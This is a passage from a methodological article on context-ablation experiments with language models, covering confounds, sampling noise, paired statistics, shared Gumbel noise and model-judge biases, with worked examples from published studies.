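Removing the history may also change the model's style. A user asked Qwen3-4B what a program for storing recipes should support, and the model's reasoning became a list of about 30 items, most of them beginning with "Also". Two turns later, the user asked about reviews and ratings. With the earlier text in the history, the model produced more than 50 such items and a bloated answer. Without the earlier text, its answer was short and well organised. This could have happened even if every item on the first list was correct, so correcting facts would not have helped, but rewriting the list as a few plain sentences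 with the same content might have.

Format can greatly affect measured accuracy. Mehta put the same questions from seven tests into five templates and collected 140,000 answers from four models. On average, the best and worst templates were 2.4 points apart for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points apart for Phi-4. Most of the variation came from answers that the scoring program could not read. When the template asked for JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually put a code-block marker in front of its answer, and only 2.8% of its answers were readable. Earlier answers can also steer a model's format, as with the results in bold, so unreadable answers are worth reporting separately from wrong ones.

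Su and colleagues changed only the character between the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 different ones. Scores on MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6 with "@" and 33.0 with "?". These figures don't carry over directly to chat messages, which have their own fixed markers, but they are far larger than many of the effects that context ablation is used to detect.

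Summaries have the same problem, because shortening an answer to one sentence also changes its layout. Eliav presented identical facts as prose, plain lines, a table or text with headings and bullet points. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by up to 48 points between these formats. Placeholders give the model a series of very short answers to imitate. If target answers become much shorter in the ablated condition, rewording the placeholder would help show whether the model is copying it.

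### The pattern of alternating roles

Huang and colleagues use placeholders partly to keep user and assistant messages alternating. Deleting the assistant messages instead leaves several user messages in a row. Models see few conversations like that in training, and the software that prepares messages for some models rejects them. Joining the user's messages into one avoids this but makes the conversation look like a single request. As with the CONCAT condition of Laban and colleagues, an improvement could then come from having fewer turns, even if the earlier answers did no harm.

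An experimenter can test the effect of the conversation's layout without the model's earlier answers by comparing two versions of the same user messages. One version keeps the messages as separate turns, with placeholders where the model's answers were, and the other joins them into a single message. Any difference in the results must come from the layout or the placeholders.

Few experiments will need every control in the table below. The ones worth running are those for changes that could plausibly explain the result.

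| What else changes | Control |
|---|---|
| The ablated model receives an added instruction | Give the same instruction with the earlier answers left in |
| The task needs information from a removed answer | State the missing fact in the user's message in both conditions, or analyse requests that stand alone |
| The user's messages reveal or repeat a removed answer | Mark these cases beforehand and report them separately |
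| The context is shorter | Use filler with the same number of tokens, in at least two kinds |
| The user's messages are closer to the end | Keep the amount of filler fixed and move it from between the messages to before them |
| The earlier mistakes are gone, and so is everything else in the answers | Correct the mistakes and keep the rest of each answer |
| The model has no earlier style or format to copy | Keep the content and rewrite the answers in another style; count unreadable target answers separately |
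| The placeholder is itself something to copy | Repeat the test with a differently worded placeholder |
| Roles no longer alternate, or there are fewer turns | Compare placeholders with the same user messages joined into one |

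## Telling an effect from sampling variation

Even when two message lists differ only in the earlier answers, the target answers may differ by chance. A model that answers £630 with the history and £680 without it might answer £680 with the history if run again. Before attributing the improvement to the removal, an experimenter has to know how much the answers vary when nothing is removed.

### Temperature and random sampling

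At each step, the network gives every possible token a score, ℓ. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(ℓ / T) / (the sum of exp(ℓ / T) over all tokens),

where T is the temperature. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, the first rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and approaches 100% as T approaches 0.

At temperature 0, the same prompt should in theory always produce the same answer. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

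The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the usual software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many there are. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied. When Thinking Machines used software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fixed order was slower. In a separate test, a batch of answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

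An experimenter using a company's servers cannot control the load on them. If they generate all the full-context answers in the afternoon and all the ablated ones at night, the conditions will differ in load as well as context. Alternating between the conditions avoids this.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness but can distort the effect. Suppose an answer is a single token, and the earlier answers raise the probability of a wrong one from 30% to 45%. At temperature 0, the model is right with or without the earlier answers, so the effect disappears. If they raise the probability from 45% to 55% instead, the model goes from always right to always wrong, and an effect of 10 percentage points is measured as 100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation. Doing so may not reduce it anyway. In one of the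 paper's examples, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Temperature 0 rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. Testing at temperature 0 makes sense when people will use the model at that setting.

### How much whole conversations vary

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per condition, partly to measure this variation. For each instruction, they took the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores, roughly the gap between a good run and a bad one. In SHARDED conversations, where the user reveals the task bit by bit, the gap averaged about 50 points, 112% more than in FULL, where the model gets the whole task at once. The 90th percentile fell by only 16%, so the models could often still do the task but did it much less consistently.

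On the four of the six tasks where answers are either right or wrong, the gap for one instruction is close to 100 if the ten runs give a mix of right and wrong answers, and close to 0 if nearly all of them agree. An average of 50 therefore suggests that the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about half of the instructions.

Lowering the temperature narrowed the gap in FULL from 17.8 points to 2.8 for GPT-4o and from 16.0 to 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini. In SHARDED, a gap of about 30 points remained for both models, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. Laban and colleagues explain that one different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

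A context ablation that keeps the history fixed and regenerates only the target answer gives runs less room to diverge. Runs can diverge more under rolling regeneration, which redoes every answer after an edit, and a simulated user who responds to each new answer adds further variation. Designs that use either one need more repetitions to detect an effect of the same size.

### From one pair to many

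A single pair can look like a rescue by chance, so it helps to repeat the test on the same conversation. Suppose the model makes errors in seven of ten runs with the history and two of ten without it. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would arise if the history made no difference. This probability, the two-sided p-value, is about 0.07, so even a difference this large is not significant at the customary 0.05 threshold. With 20 runs per condition and the same error rates (14 errors against 4), p falls to about 0.004.

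However many times the experimenter repeats it, one conversation shows only what happens in that conversation. To estimate an average effect, they need many. Here are 200 invented pairs, each from a different conversation:

| | Right without the earlier answers | Wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the earlier answers | 120 both right | 12 harmed |
| Wrong with the earlier answers | 28 rescued | 40 both wrong |

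The error rate is 34% with the earlier answers and 26% without them, a difference of 8 percentage points. The uncertainty of that difference depends on how often the two answers in a pair disagree. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the estimate, is

√[((28 + 12)/200 − 0.08²) / 200] ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2 to 14 points. The exact McNemar test, which ignores the 160 pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, leads to the same conclusion. If removing the earlier answers had no effect on average, each of the other 40 pairs would be equally likely to be a rescue or a harm, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would be about 0.017.

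An experimenter who treated the two conditions as unrelated samples would calculate a standard error of

√[(0.34 × 0.66 + 0.26 × 0.74) / 200] ≈ 0.046,

and an interval from about −1 to 17 points, which includes zero. The data are the same, but this calculation ignores the fact that both conditions faced the same questions. Easy questions tend to produce two right answers and hard ones two wrong answers, and pairing stops this difference in difficulty from counting as noise.

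*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used this design to test three models on the same 48 tasks with and without their earlier replies in the context. In 34 of the 144 pairs, the model succeeded only without the replies, and in 5 it succeeded only with them, a difference of 20 percentage points. The paper applies the exact McNemar test to each model separately and adjusts the p-values because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The test does not show why the replies did harm. For example, one of the models, Mistral-7B, tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn when its own replies were in the context, which is a failure but not a carried-over mistake.

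A difference that could be due to chance does not show that the history has no effect. If the 40 disagreements had split 20 to 20, the estimate would be zero, but the interval would still run from −6 to 6 points. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 1,900 pairs at the same rate of disagreement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares versions of a model, sets limits in advance within which a difference counts as negligible. To conclude that earlier answers do not matter, an experimenter could do the same and check that the whole interval falls within the limits.

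### More conversations or more answers

The result of a context ablation can vary by chance with the tokens the model samples and with the conversations the experimenter chooses. Wang (2025) separates these two sources of variation in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Generating several answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces the variation from sampling tokens, but not the variation from the choice of questions.

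Miller gives a formula that covers both. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the 0.05 threshold, an experimenter needs about

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²(full)/K + σ²(ablated)/K) / δ²

conversations. Here K is the number of answers per condition in each conversation, ω² measures how much the true effect varies between conversations, and the two σ² terms measure how much the score varies when the model answers the same list again. Take invented values of 0.02 for ω² and 0.0875 for each σ², and an effect of 5 points. With one answer per condition, the experimenter needs about 610 conversations. With four, 200 are enough, but the total number of answers rises from 1,220 to 1,600. So if suitable conversations are plentiful, the better use of the same budget is to add conversations. If they are scarce, repeated answers can make up for some of the shortage.

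Wang examined a very large number of paired comparisons between models and found that sampling answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging may help even more in context ablation, because the same model answers both lists and will often have similar difficulty with a question in each. But if the earlier answers help in some conversations and hurt in others, ω² is large, and extra answers soon stop being useful.

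### Pairs from the same conversation

The calculations so far assume that every pair comes from a separate conversation. Many experiments take several target answers from each conversation, as Huang and colleagues do, so the pairs are not independent. In the concert conversation, the wrong seat count can make both the takings and the profit wrong. If removing it corrects both answers, a table of pairs shows two rescues, although both come from removing the same mistake.

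Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for the similarity of cases from the same group. The formula adds a term for every two cases in a group, and the term is positive when both lie on the same side of the average:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄),

where each d is the difference in score within one pair, d̄ is the average difference, and the sum runs over all ordered combinations of two different pairs i and j from the same conversation. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error of Anthropic models' scores three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%.

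Suppose the 200 invented pairs came from 40 conversations, with five target answers in each, and the differences within a conversation had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would then be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the interval would widen from 2–14 points to about −1 to 17, cancelling all the precision gained by pairing. The McNemar test also assumes independent pairs, so its result would overstate the evidence for an effect.

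The bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. A program draws conversations at random from the data, allowing repeats, and keeps all the pairs from each one. It then recalculates the effect. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) uses this method with models that answer questions about videos. It draws videos rather than individual questions, because several questions concern the same video. Deleting the earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

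Repeated answers to the same message list are also a cluster, so ten answers in each of 20 conversations are not 200 independent cases. Miller therefore averages the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Answers from several models to the same tasks are clustered too, which is a good reason to analyse each model separately.

### Why many errors disappear on a second try

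Experimenters often start by collecting wrong answers, because they want to explain the errors. They then remove the earlier answers from the context and have the model answer the same questions again. Suppose the model has a 30% error rate on every question, whatever the history. All the collected answers are wrong because they were selected for being wrong, but the model will still be wrong only 30% of the time when it answers again. So 70% of the errors would disappear even if the prompt were unchanged.

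A group chosen for an extreme result will on average be less extreme when measured again, because some of its members were there by chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A user who starts a new conversation after a bad one will see the same pattern. Laban and colleagues recommend starting over, and they note that randomness alone may lead to a better outcome.

The share that disappears depends on the questions. In the earlier example of half easy questions with a 10% error rate and half hard ones with 70%, most of the errors come from hard questions, and only 37.5% disappear on a second try. An experimenter can't read the right figure off the overall error rate, which is 40%. In general, if e is a question's probability of an error, the expected share is

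average of e(1 − e) / average of e.

The experimenter can measure sampling variation with an unedited replay, which generates the answer again with the history unchanged. If removing the earlier answers fixes 75 of 100 selected errors and an unedited replay fixes 70, the removal accounts for about 5 of the fixes. The replay must use the same selected cases, model and settings as the edited version, and regenerate the same turns. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses the same logic in its null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model.

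A simple way to account for this is to use the recorded wrong answer only to select the case, then generate a new answer under each condition and compare the two. If the recorded error was bad luck, both new answers have the same chance of avoiding it. The comparison can also show cases where ablation makes the answer worse. The estimate applies to cases like those selected, where the model errs more often than usual, and not to all conversations.

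Searching for the one answer that caused an error makes the problem worse. Suppose an experimenter replaces each of five earlier answers in turn, generating one new target answer each time. If the error rate is 30% regardless of the replacement, the chance that at least one replacement appears to fix the error is 1 − 0.3⁵, or more than 99%. To identify the answer that caused the error, the experimenter would have to repeat the successful replacement and compare the results with an equal number of unedited replays.

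Unedited replay also shows how many harmed cases to expect from sampling variation alone. In the invented table, 12 answers went from right to wrong when the earlier answers were removed. If about 12 right answers also become wrong when the model answers again with the full history, the 12 cases in the table are no evidence that the removal did harm. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, points out that a model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models.

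### Sharing the random numbers

The software uses random numbers to pick tokens. If it used the same ones in both conditions, some of the chance variation would cancel out. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, developed this idea for comparing models. They use the Gumbel-max rule:

next token = the token with the largest value of log p(token) + g(token).

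The software draws a separate noise value g for every possible token from the Gumbel distribution, for example by calculating −log(−log u) from a random number u between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest log p + g, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This selects each token with probability exactly p, as ordinary sampling does, but the randomness is now in the noise values, which the software can store and reuse with a different prompt.

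In the concert example, treat "630" (wrong) and "680" (right) as single tokens, and suppose that the noise values are 0.5 and 0.3.

| Probability of "630" and "680" | log p + g for "630" | log p + g for "680" | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40%, with the full history | −0.01 | −0.62 | 630 |
| 50% and 50%, after a removal with a small effect | −0.19 | −0.39 | 630 |
| 30% and 70%, after a removal with a large effect | −0.70 | −0.06 | 680 |

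With the noise fixed, the choice changes only if the probabilities have shifted far enough, whereas new noise could change it even if they had not shifted.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible one-token answers and both conditions use the same random numbers, the condition more likely to be right is right whenever the other one is. Suppose the error probability on every question is 35% with the history and 30% without it. With separate random numbers, 24.5% of pairs will be rescues (wrong with the history, right without it) and 19.5% will be harms (the reverse). With shared ones, 5% will be rescues and none will be harms. The effect is 5 points either way, but sharing reduces the variance of the difference from 0.4375 to 0.0475, so the experimenter needs about a ninth as many pairs for the same precision. In this example, sampling alone accounts for all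 of the harms and most of the rescues seen with separate random numbers.

For longer answers the saving depends on how closely the two scores move together:

variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the two conditions tend to be right on the same questions under the same noise. Comparing two small Llama models on computer science questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples for the same precision. For very similar models the saving reached 75%, and for very different ones there was none. They varied the model and kept the prompt, but the formula applies just as well when the experimenter keeps the model and varies the history.

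Sharing noise helps less once two answers diverge. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a short story about Captain Lyra's search for a legendary island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest with the same noise. The new version matched the old one word for word through the next sentence and into the one after, then diverged. Lyra loses her crew and family and ends up alone, while Maeve wishes for her lost love and he returns. With new noise, the stories diverged after a few words.

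Each noise value is tied to a position in the answer. If one answer contains an extra word, the noise that helped choose "680" in the first answer may help choose a comma in the second. From then on, sharing noise values has little advantage over drawing separate ones. The method is most useful for short answers, because long explanations and hidden reasoning give the answers many opportunities to diverge before they reach a result.

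Sharing the noise also requires control over the sampling. With an open model, an experimenter can often do this by starting both answers from the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random values. Wang warns that fixing the seed is a brittle way to reduce noise. On a company's server, the experimenter may not be able to set a seed or see the token probabilities, and the rounding differences that Thinking Machines found can still make two answers differ.

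*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for inferring noise that could have produced a recorded answer when the original noise was not stored. At each position, the method samples only from noise values that would have made the model choose the recorded token. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use a version of this method on student essays. They infer noise that would have led a model to write the essay, then reuse it with a request for a better score, so that the improved version stays close to the original.

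Such inferred noise could mislead someone studying errors. An unedited replay with that noise will reproduce the recorded answer, including the mistake, so it will appear that no errors disappear by chance. But even an irrelevant edit, like changing Lyra to Maeve, can make the new answer diverge from the recorded one. The rest of the answer is then close to a new random sample, which could be right by chance. The experimenter can check for this by making an edit that should not matter, such as rewording a placeholder, and counting how many errors it fixes.

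## Effects on answer quality in real conversations

Experiments on the effect of earlier answers often use tasks that researchers built for testing, such as a math problem split into pieces. Real users also change the subject, ask for revisions or paste in error messages, so the earlier answers may be essential for one message and useless for the next. Huang and colleagues took their 350 conversations from WildChat and from ShareLM, which combines several collections of conversations between people and models. The topics included coding, math, science, business, education and creative writing.

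Three of the four models tested, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, are open and have roughly 4, 8 and 20 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-5.2, was one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. For each user message after the first, GPT-5 compared the model's full-context answer with its ablated-context answer on two criteria. "Quality" covered completeness, accuracy, clarity and helpfulness, and "on-topic" covered relevance and the absence of repetition and filler.

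| What the model read instead of the full history | Models with comparable quality | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and one-sentence summaries of the answers | 3 of 4 | Often better than full context |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | Often as good |
| The user's messages and placeholders (assistant-omitted) | 1 of 4 | Modest loss of quality, about equally on-topic |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | Large loss |

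Summaries and the last exchange took up only about an eighth of the context. The paper's first version, from February 2026, concluded that quality often stayed comparable when the assistant's answers were omitted altogether. In an abstract for ICLR, Huang and colleagues described "up to a 10x reduction in context length" and said that the user's messages alone were enough for many follow-ups. The current version instead relies mainly on the summaries and the last exchange.

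### Which requests need the earlier answers

Part of the explanation is that 36.4% of later messages were new requests. Huang and colleagues broke down the results by kind of request for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, which both did worse overall without the earlier answers. On new requests, the full-context and assistant-omitted answers did about equally well. On follow-ups, the assistant-omitted answer won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2, averaged over the two criteria.

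The researchers read 50 follow-ups that went better without the earlier answers and found that many gave enough detail for the model to start from scratch. In one conversation, a user listed the disks available for a home storage server and asked for a design, then later asked for a revised plan, saying that redundancy, space and replacement cost mattered most. The model could draw up a new plan from the list and the priorities without seeing the old one. Follow-ups like this may explain why the figure is as high as 30% even for messages about a text the model couldn't see.

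It is less obvious why the last exchange was so often enough, since about 60% of the later messages in 150 of the WildChat conversations referred to something before it. Perhaps the latest answer often contains the current version of a program or text, so the model doesn't need the older versions.

The average result therefore depends on the mix of requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two conditions tie on new requests, while on follow-ups full context wins 60% of the comparisons and omission wins 30%. With 36.4% new requests, full context leads by 19 percentage points overall. If 80% of the requests were new, it would lead by only 6, although omitting earlier answers would affect follow-ups just as much. The choice of conversations affects this mix. For the first version of the paper, the researchers kept only conversations containing at least one of a list of technical keywords,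 such as "algebra", "python" or "error". Some of the keywords, including "class" and "method", are so common that the filter also kept conversations about literature.

Because the need for earlier answers varies so much, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide before each new answer whether to omit them. The resulting answers matched or beat those given with full context on 88% to 93% of turns, and used 38% to 49% fewer tokens. However, turns where the classifier kept the earlier answers count as matches by definition. The classifier also predicted the judge's preferences only weakly, with an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases) of 0.61 out of 1.

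### Another model's answers or the model's own

The main experiment used recorded answers from other models, so any claim about a model's own answers depends on a second run, in which each model was given its own earlier answers. This second run was the main experiment in the first version of the paper.

DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better with full context when the history contained the recorded answers, but did better with the answers omitted when the history contained their own. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did better with full context in both cases. So the claim that models do better without their own earlier answers holds for at most two of the four models, and only for judged quality.

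The reversal does not necessarily mean that a model's own answers are more harmful than another model's. The users wrote their messages in reply to the recorded answers, so those messages fitted the history less well in the second run. In one conversation about a chat program, the user asked for private messages sent with a JSON command and then complained that the program "does not seem to use json". This complaint would be false if the tested model had used JSON correctly in its own version. A model that could see its working code might then "repair" it, while a model that saw only a placeholder would write a new program that uses JSON, as the user wanted. Such mismatches make a model's own history less useful than it would be in a real conversation.

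The history may also have included the models' earlier reasoning. The three open models reason before they answer, and in one of the paper's examples a model's earlier reasoning stayed in its history. Huang and colleagues suspected that long, noisy reasoning from earlier turns was making later answers worse. The recorded answers from GPT-4 models included no such reasoning. The reversal for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS could therefore come from the reasoning, the mismatched messages or the models' own mistakes. The result for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 is easier to interpret. Their own answers helped overall, even though the user's messages responded to another model's answers.

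### What counts as comparable

The counts in the table depend on the definition of "comparable", and the paper gives two. The text requires the bounds of the two 95% confidence intervals to be no more than 10 points apart, while the caption of the results table requires the win rates themselves to be within 10 points of each other.

These rules can give different results. With 350 conversations of five to ten exchanges, there are between 1,400 and 3,150 comparisons per model and condition. With 2,000 comparisons, the interval around a win rate of 40% extends about 2 points in each direction. If the rule in the text refers to the nearest bounds, two win rates could differ by about 14 points and still pass. The rule would also be easier to pass with less data. With only 100 comparisons, each interval would extend almost 10 points in each direction, and win rates that differ by nearly 30 points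 would count as comparable.

The rule in the caption avoids this but ignores uncertainty. Suppose full context wins 45% of 2,000 comparisons, omission wins 36% and the rest are ties. The gap of 9 points passes. Its standard error is

√[(0.45 + 0.36 − 0.09²) / 2000] ≈ 0.020,

so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 13 points. It excludes zero, which means that the earlier answers did improve quality, and it includes gaps larger than 10. Clustering within conversations would probably widen it further. A rule that required the whole interval to lie within the limits would not call these two conditions comparable.

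Equal win rates could mean that the history made little difference, or that it helped with some messages and hurt with others. An unedited replay, in which the judge compares two full-context answers to the same message, would help to distinguish these cases. The share of ties would show how often the judge picks a winner when the answers differ only by chance. Judges may do this often. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests model judges in several languages, reports that the five best judges unanimously contradicted the human annotators on 8.9% of comparisons. In 57% of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotators saw a tie.

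### What the judge could see

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists several known weaknesses of model judges, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a tendency to favour answers that are long, stylised or written by the judge itself. Huang and colleagues shuffled the answers to address the order effect. Any tendency of the judge to favour its own writing should matter little here, since the same model wrote both answers in each pair.

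A harder problem is that GPT-5 also read the earlier answers. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested how such surrounding text affects a judge's ratings. They had a model answer a question, read the views of six invented people and answer again. Six judge models then rated the final answer from 1 to 5, once without the six views and once with them. The ratings changed although the answer was identical, and the changes went in opposite directions for different judges. Guerra and colleagues compare this to clinical trials, in which the clinicians who assess patients often don't know who received which treatment.

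The conversation history could mislead the judge in the same way it misleads the model. If GPT-5 judged the concert conversation and accepted the statement that the hall has 206 seats, the wrong profit of £630 would seem to follow and the correct £680 would look like a mistake. Judges can defer to a false statement even when they have evidence against it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge model confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but still failed the agent's work after reading a false cue that it attributed to an expert.

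In the first version of the paper, a judge given the whole history preferred the full-context answers from Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. When Huang and colleagues repeated the judging with only the user's messages, the assistant-omitted answers did as well or better for all four models. In the current version, they claim more cautiously that omission "often" performed comparably.

The second judge can also be wrong, because without the earlier answers it can't detect some of the harm that omitting them does. For the user who wrote that the second reference was not working, both answers offer a plausible replacement, and the user's messages alone don't show which one fixes the problem. The judge may well call a tie, or choose the wrong answer because it is better written.

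The two judges therefore make different kinds of mistakes, and which one is better depends on the request. A judge doesn't need earlier answers to assess the response to a new request, so hiding them does no harm. If a follow-up refers to an earlier answer, the judge needs to see that answer, but the experimenter could leave out the other earlier answers and mark any known mistakes in the one shown.

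Whether the judge saw the models' reasoning mattered less. In the main experiment, GPT-5 read the three open models' reasoning as well as their final answers, though a user might never see that reasoning. When it judged only the final answers, full context still beat omission on quality for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, where full context and omission had been nearly tied, the results shifted slightly in opposite directions.

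To check GPT-5's verdicts, one author judged a sample of 80 pairs and agreed with GPT-5 on 74 of them, or 92.5%. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 97%. This agreement is good enough for telling a clearly better answer from a worse one, but the paper's conclusions depend on small gaps between win rates, so it also matters whether the six disagreements favored one condition. In the worst case, GPT-5 would have picked the same condition in all six pairs when the other deserved to win. Errors of that kind in 7.5% of all pairs would shift the gap by 15 points, more than the 10 that separate "comparable" from "worse".

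Adding more model judges would not replace a larger human check. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other more (0.46) than with people (0.28), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their errors overlapped, so a majority vote would often repeat the same mistake.

### Shorter answers and correct answers

GPT-5 judged quality on four criteria, only one of which was accuracy. An answer could also win by being clearer or more to the point, and removing text from the history tends to change both. When summaries replaced the earlier answers, the median length of the new answers fell by roughly 25% across the four models.

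Two of the paper's examples show different ways such wins can arise. In the first, a user was learning about RMSProp, a method that adjusts the size of a neural network's training steps. The user asked whether it would slow the network down when the network was far from the solution. With the full history, the model wrote more than 11,000 characters, mostly about the method's benefits, the subject of the previous question. With summaries, it wrote fewer than 4,000 and kept closer to the new question. GPT-5 preferred the shorter answer as clearer and "largely accurate". The user would probably agree, but this preference is weak evidence of how many errors either answer contained.

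In the other example, the user asked for a small test function that splits a Hebrew text into segments. The model's first answer had been 36,000 characters long and contained a different function, which worked on a table of data. With that answer in the history, the model reused its code and never wrote the function the user wanted, but it did write the function when a one-sentence summary replaced the answer. The full-context answer therefore failed at the task regardless of its length, yet this example and the previous one each count as one win for summaries.

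Length can also affect how accurate an answer appears. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false regardless of the conversation history. An answer with 40 claims will contain two false ones on average, and an answer with 15 claims will contain fewer than one. A judge looking for mistakes will find more in the longer answer, even though each claim is equally likely to be false in both. The number of errors per answer and the share of false claims are both reasonable measures, but they can lead to different conclusions.

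Qwen3-4B's output was limited to 1,024 tokens, which makes the lengths even harder to compare. GPT-5's criticisms were that one of the model's solutions stopped before calculating the depth the user had asked for, and that another answer was a long internal monologue with no usable fix. If the limit cut off more of the full-context answers than the summary-based ones, summaries could have done better with Qwen3-4B partly because their answers had room to finish.

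The limit is less likely to explain the omission result. Qwen3-4B did better with full context than with placeholders, so if the limit mainly hurt full-context answers, the history helped more than the measurements show. GPT-5.2, which ran with OpenAI's default settings, also did better with full context. The limit could instead have hurt the placeholder answers more, since some models reason for longer when the context is short. Running Qwen3-4B again with a higher limit would show whether the verdicts change.

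A judge without an answer key may also fail to recognize a correct answer. Guerra and colleagues gave their judges answers known to be correct. The judges rated these 4 or 5 out of 5 in 73.3% of cases when they relied on their own knowledge, and in 97.5% when they could see the reference answer. Most real conversations have no reference answer, but an experimenter can still check some results, for instance by running the code or looking up whether a cited article exists. The experimenter could score these separately for accuracy.

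Removing a model's earlier replies can affect accuracy and judged quality differently. In *The Cost of Conversation*, it raised accuracy for all six video models, but in Huang and colleagues' study it lowered judged quality for most models. The two studies also used different tasks. The video models could get everything they needed from the video and the user's messages, while many of the real users in Huang and colleagues' study were asking about something the assistant had written.

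## Effects on factual and mathematical errors

Experimenters can measure errors more directly by following a particular false claim from one answer to the next, or by scoring answers to problems with known solutions, than by asking a judge which of two answers is better. The judge's preference gives little information about how many errors either answer contains.

### A test for carried-over errors

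To conclude that a model carried over a false claim, an experimenter must show that the claim appears in an earlier answer, that it recurs in the target answer, and that it recurs less often when the earlier answer is removed. The experimenter can check the first two by reading the transcript, but the third requires an ablation with several target answers per condition.

Let r(full) be the probability that the target answer contains the claim, or a result derived from it, when the model reads the whole history, and let r(omitted) be the same probability when the earlier answers are removed. Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a battle in 90% of its answers with the full history and 80% without the earlier answers. The model usually gives the wrong date either way, so the earlier answer adds little. If r(omitted) were 30%, at least two thirds of the repetitions would depend on the earlier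 answer, since (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 ≈ 0.67.

Measuring how many carried-over errors disappear is different from measuring the error rate. Without the earlier answer, the model may stop repeating its old mistake but make a new one, so the answer is still wrong. An earlier answer that contains no errors can also cause a later one.

Huang and colleagues use a broader term, "context pollution", for errors, invented facts and habits of style that spread from a model's earlier answers to later ones. One of their examples comes close to showing that an error depended on an earlier answer. A user asked Qwen3 for a research paper on novels with child narrators written after *Huckleberry Finn*. The model included Sylvia Plath's *The Bell Jar*, though its narrator is a college student, and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, though its narrator is a grown woman. The user then supplied an essay that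 mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract. The model again named both novels as key texts when its earlier answer was in the history. When a placeholder replaced that answer, the model named neither and discussed Dickens, Twain and contemporary writers.

Since the user's essay didn't mention the two novels, the model's own list is the most likely source. The assistant-omitted history still included the request that first produced the list, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But there was only one answer per condition, so r(full) and r(omitted) remain unknown. Another checker might also count more errors, because the analysis doesn't mention that *Lord of the Flies*, which has no child narrator either, appears in both full-context answers.

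### Avoiding an error by claiming less

In another conversation, a user asked GPT-5.2 about "Cash for Clunkers", a 2009 US program that paid people to trade in old cars for more efficient ones. The user later linked to a working paper by Mian and Sufi and asked for a summary. With the full history, GPT-5.2 credited the paper to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who wrote a different paper. With placeholders, it summarised the paper without naming any authors.

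Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong names came from the model's first answer, which probably drew on the work of Busse and the others, but the part of that answer they quote doesn't mention Busse or the others. The case therefore fails the first step of the test. GPT-5.2 may have recalled the wrong names when it wrote the summary, which it could have done without any history.

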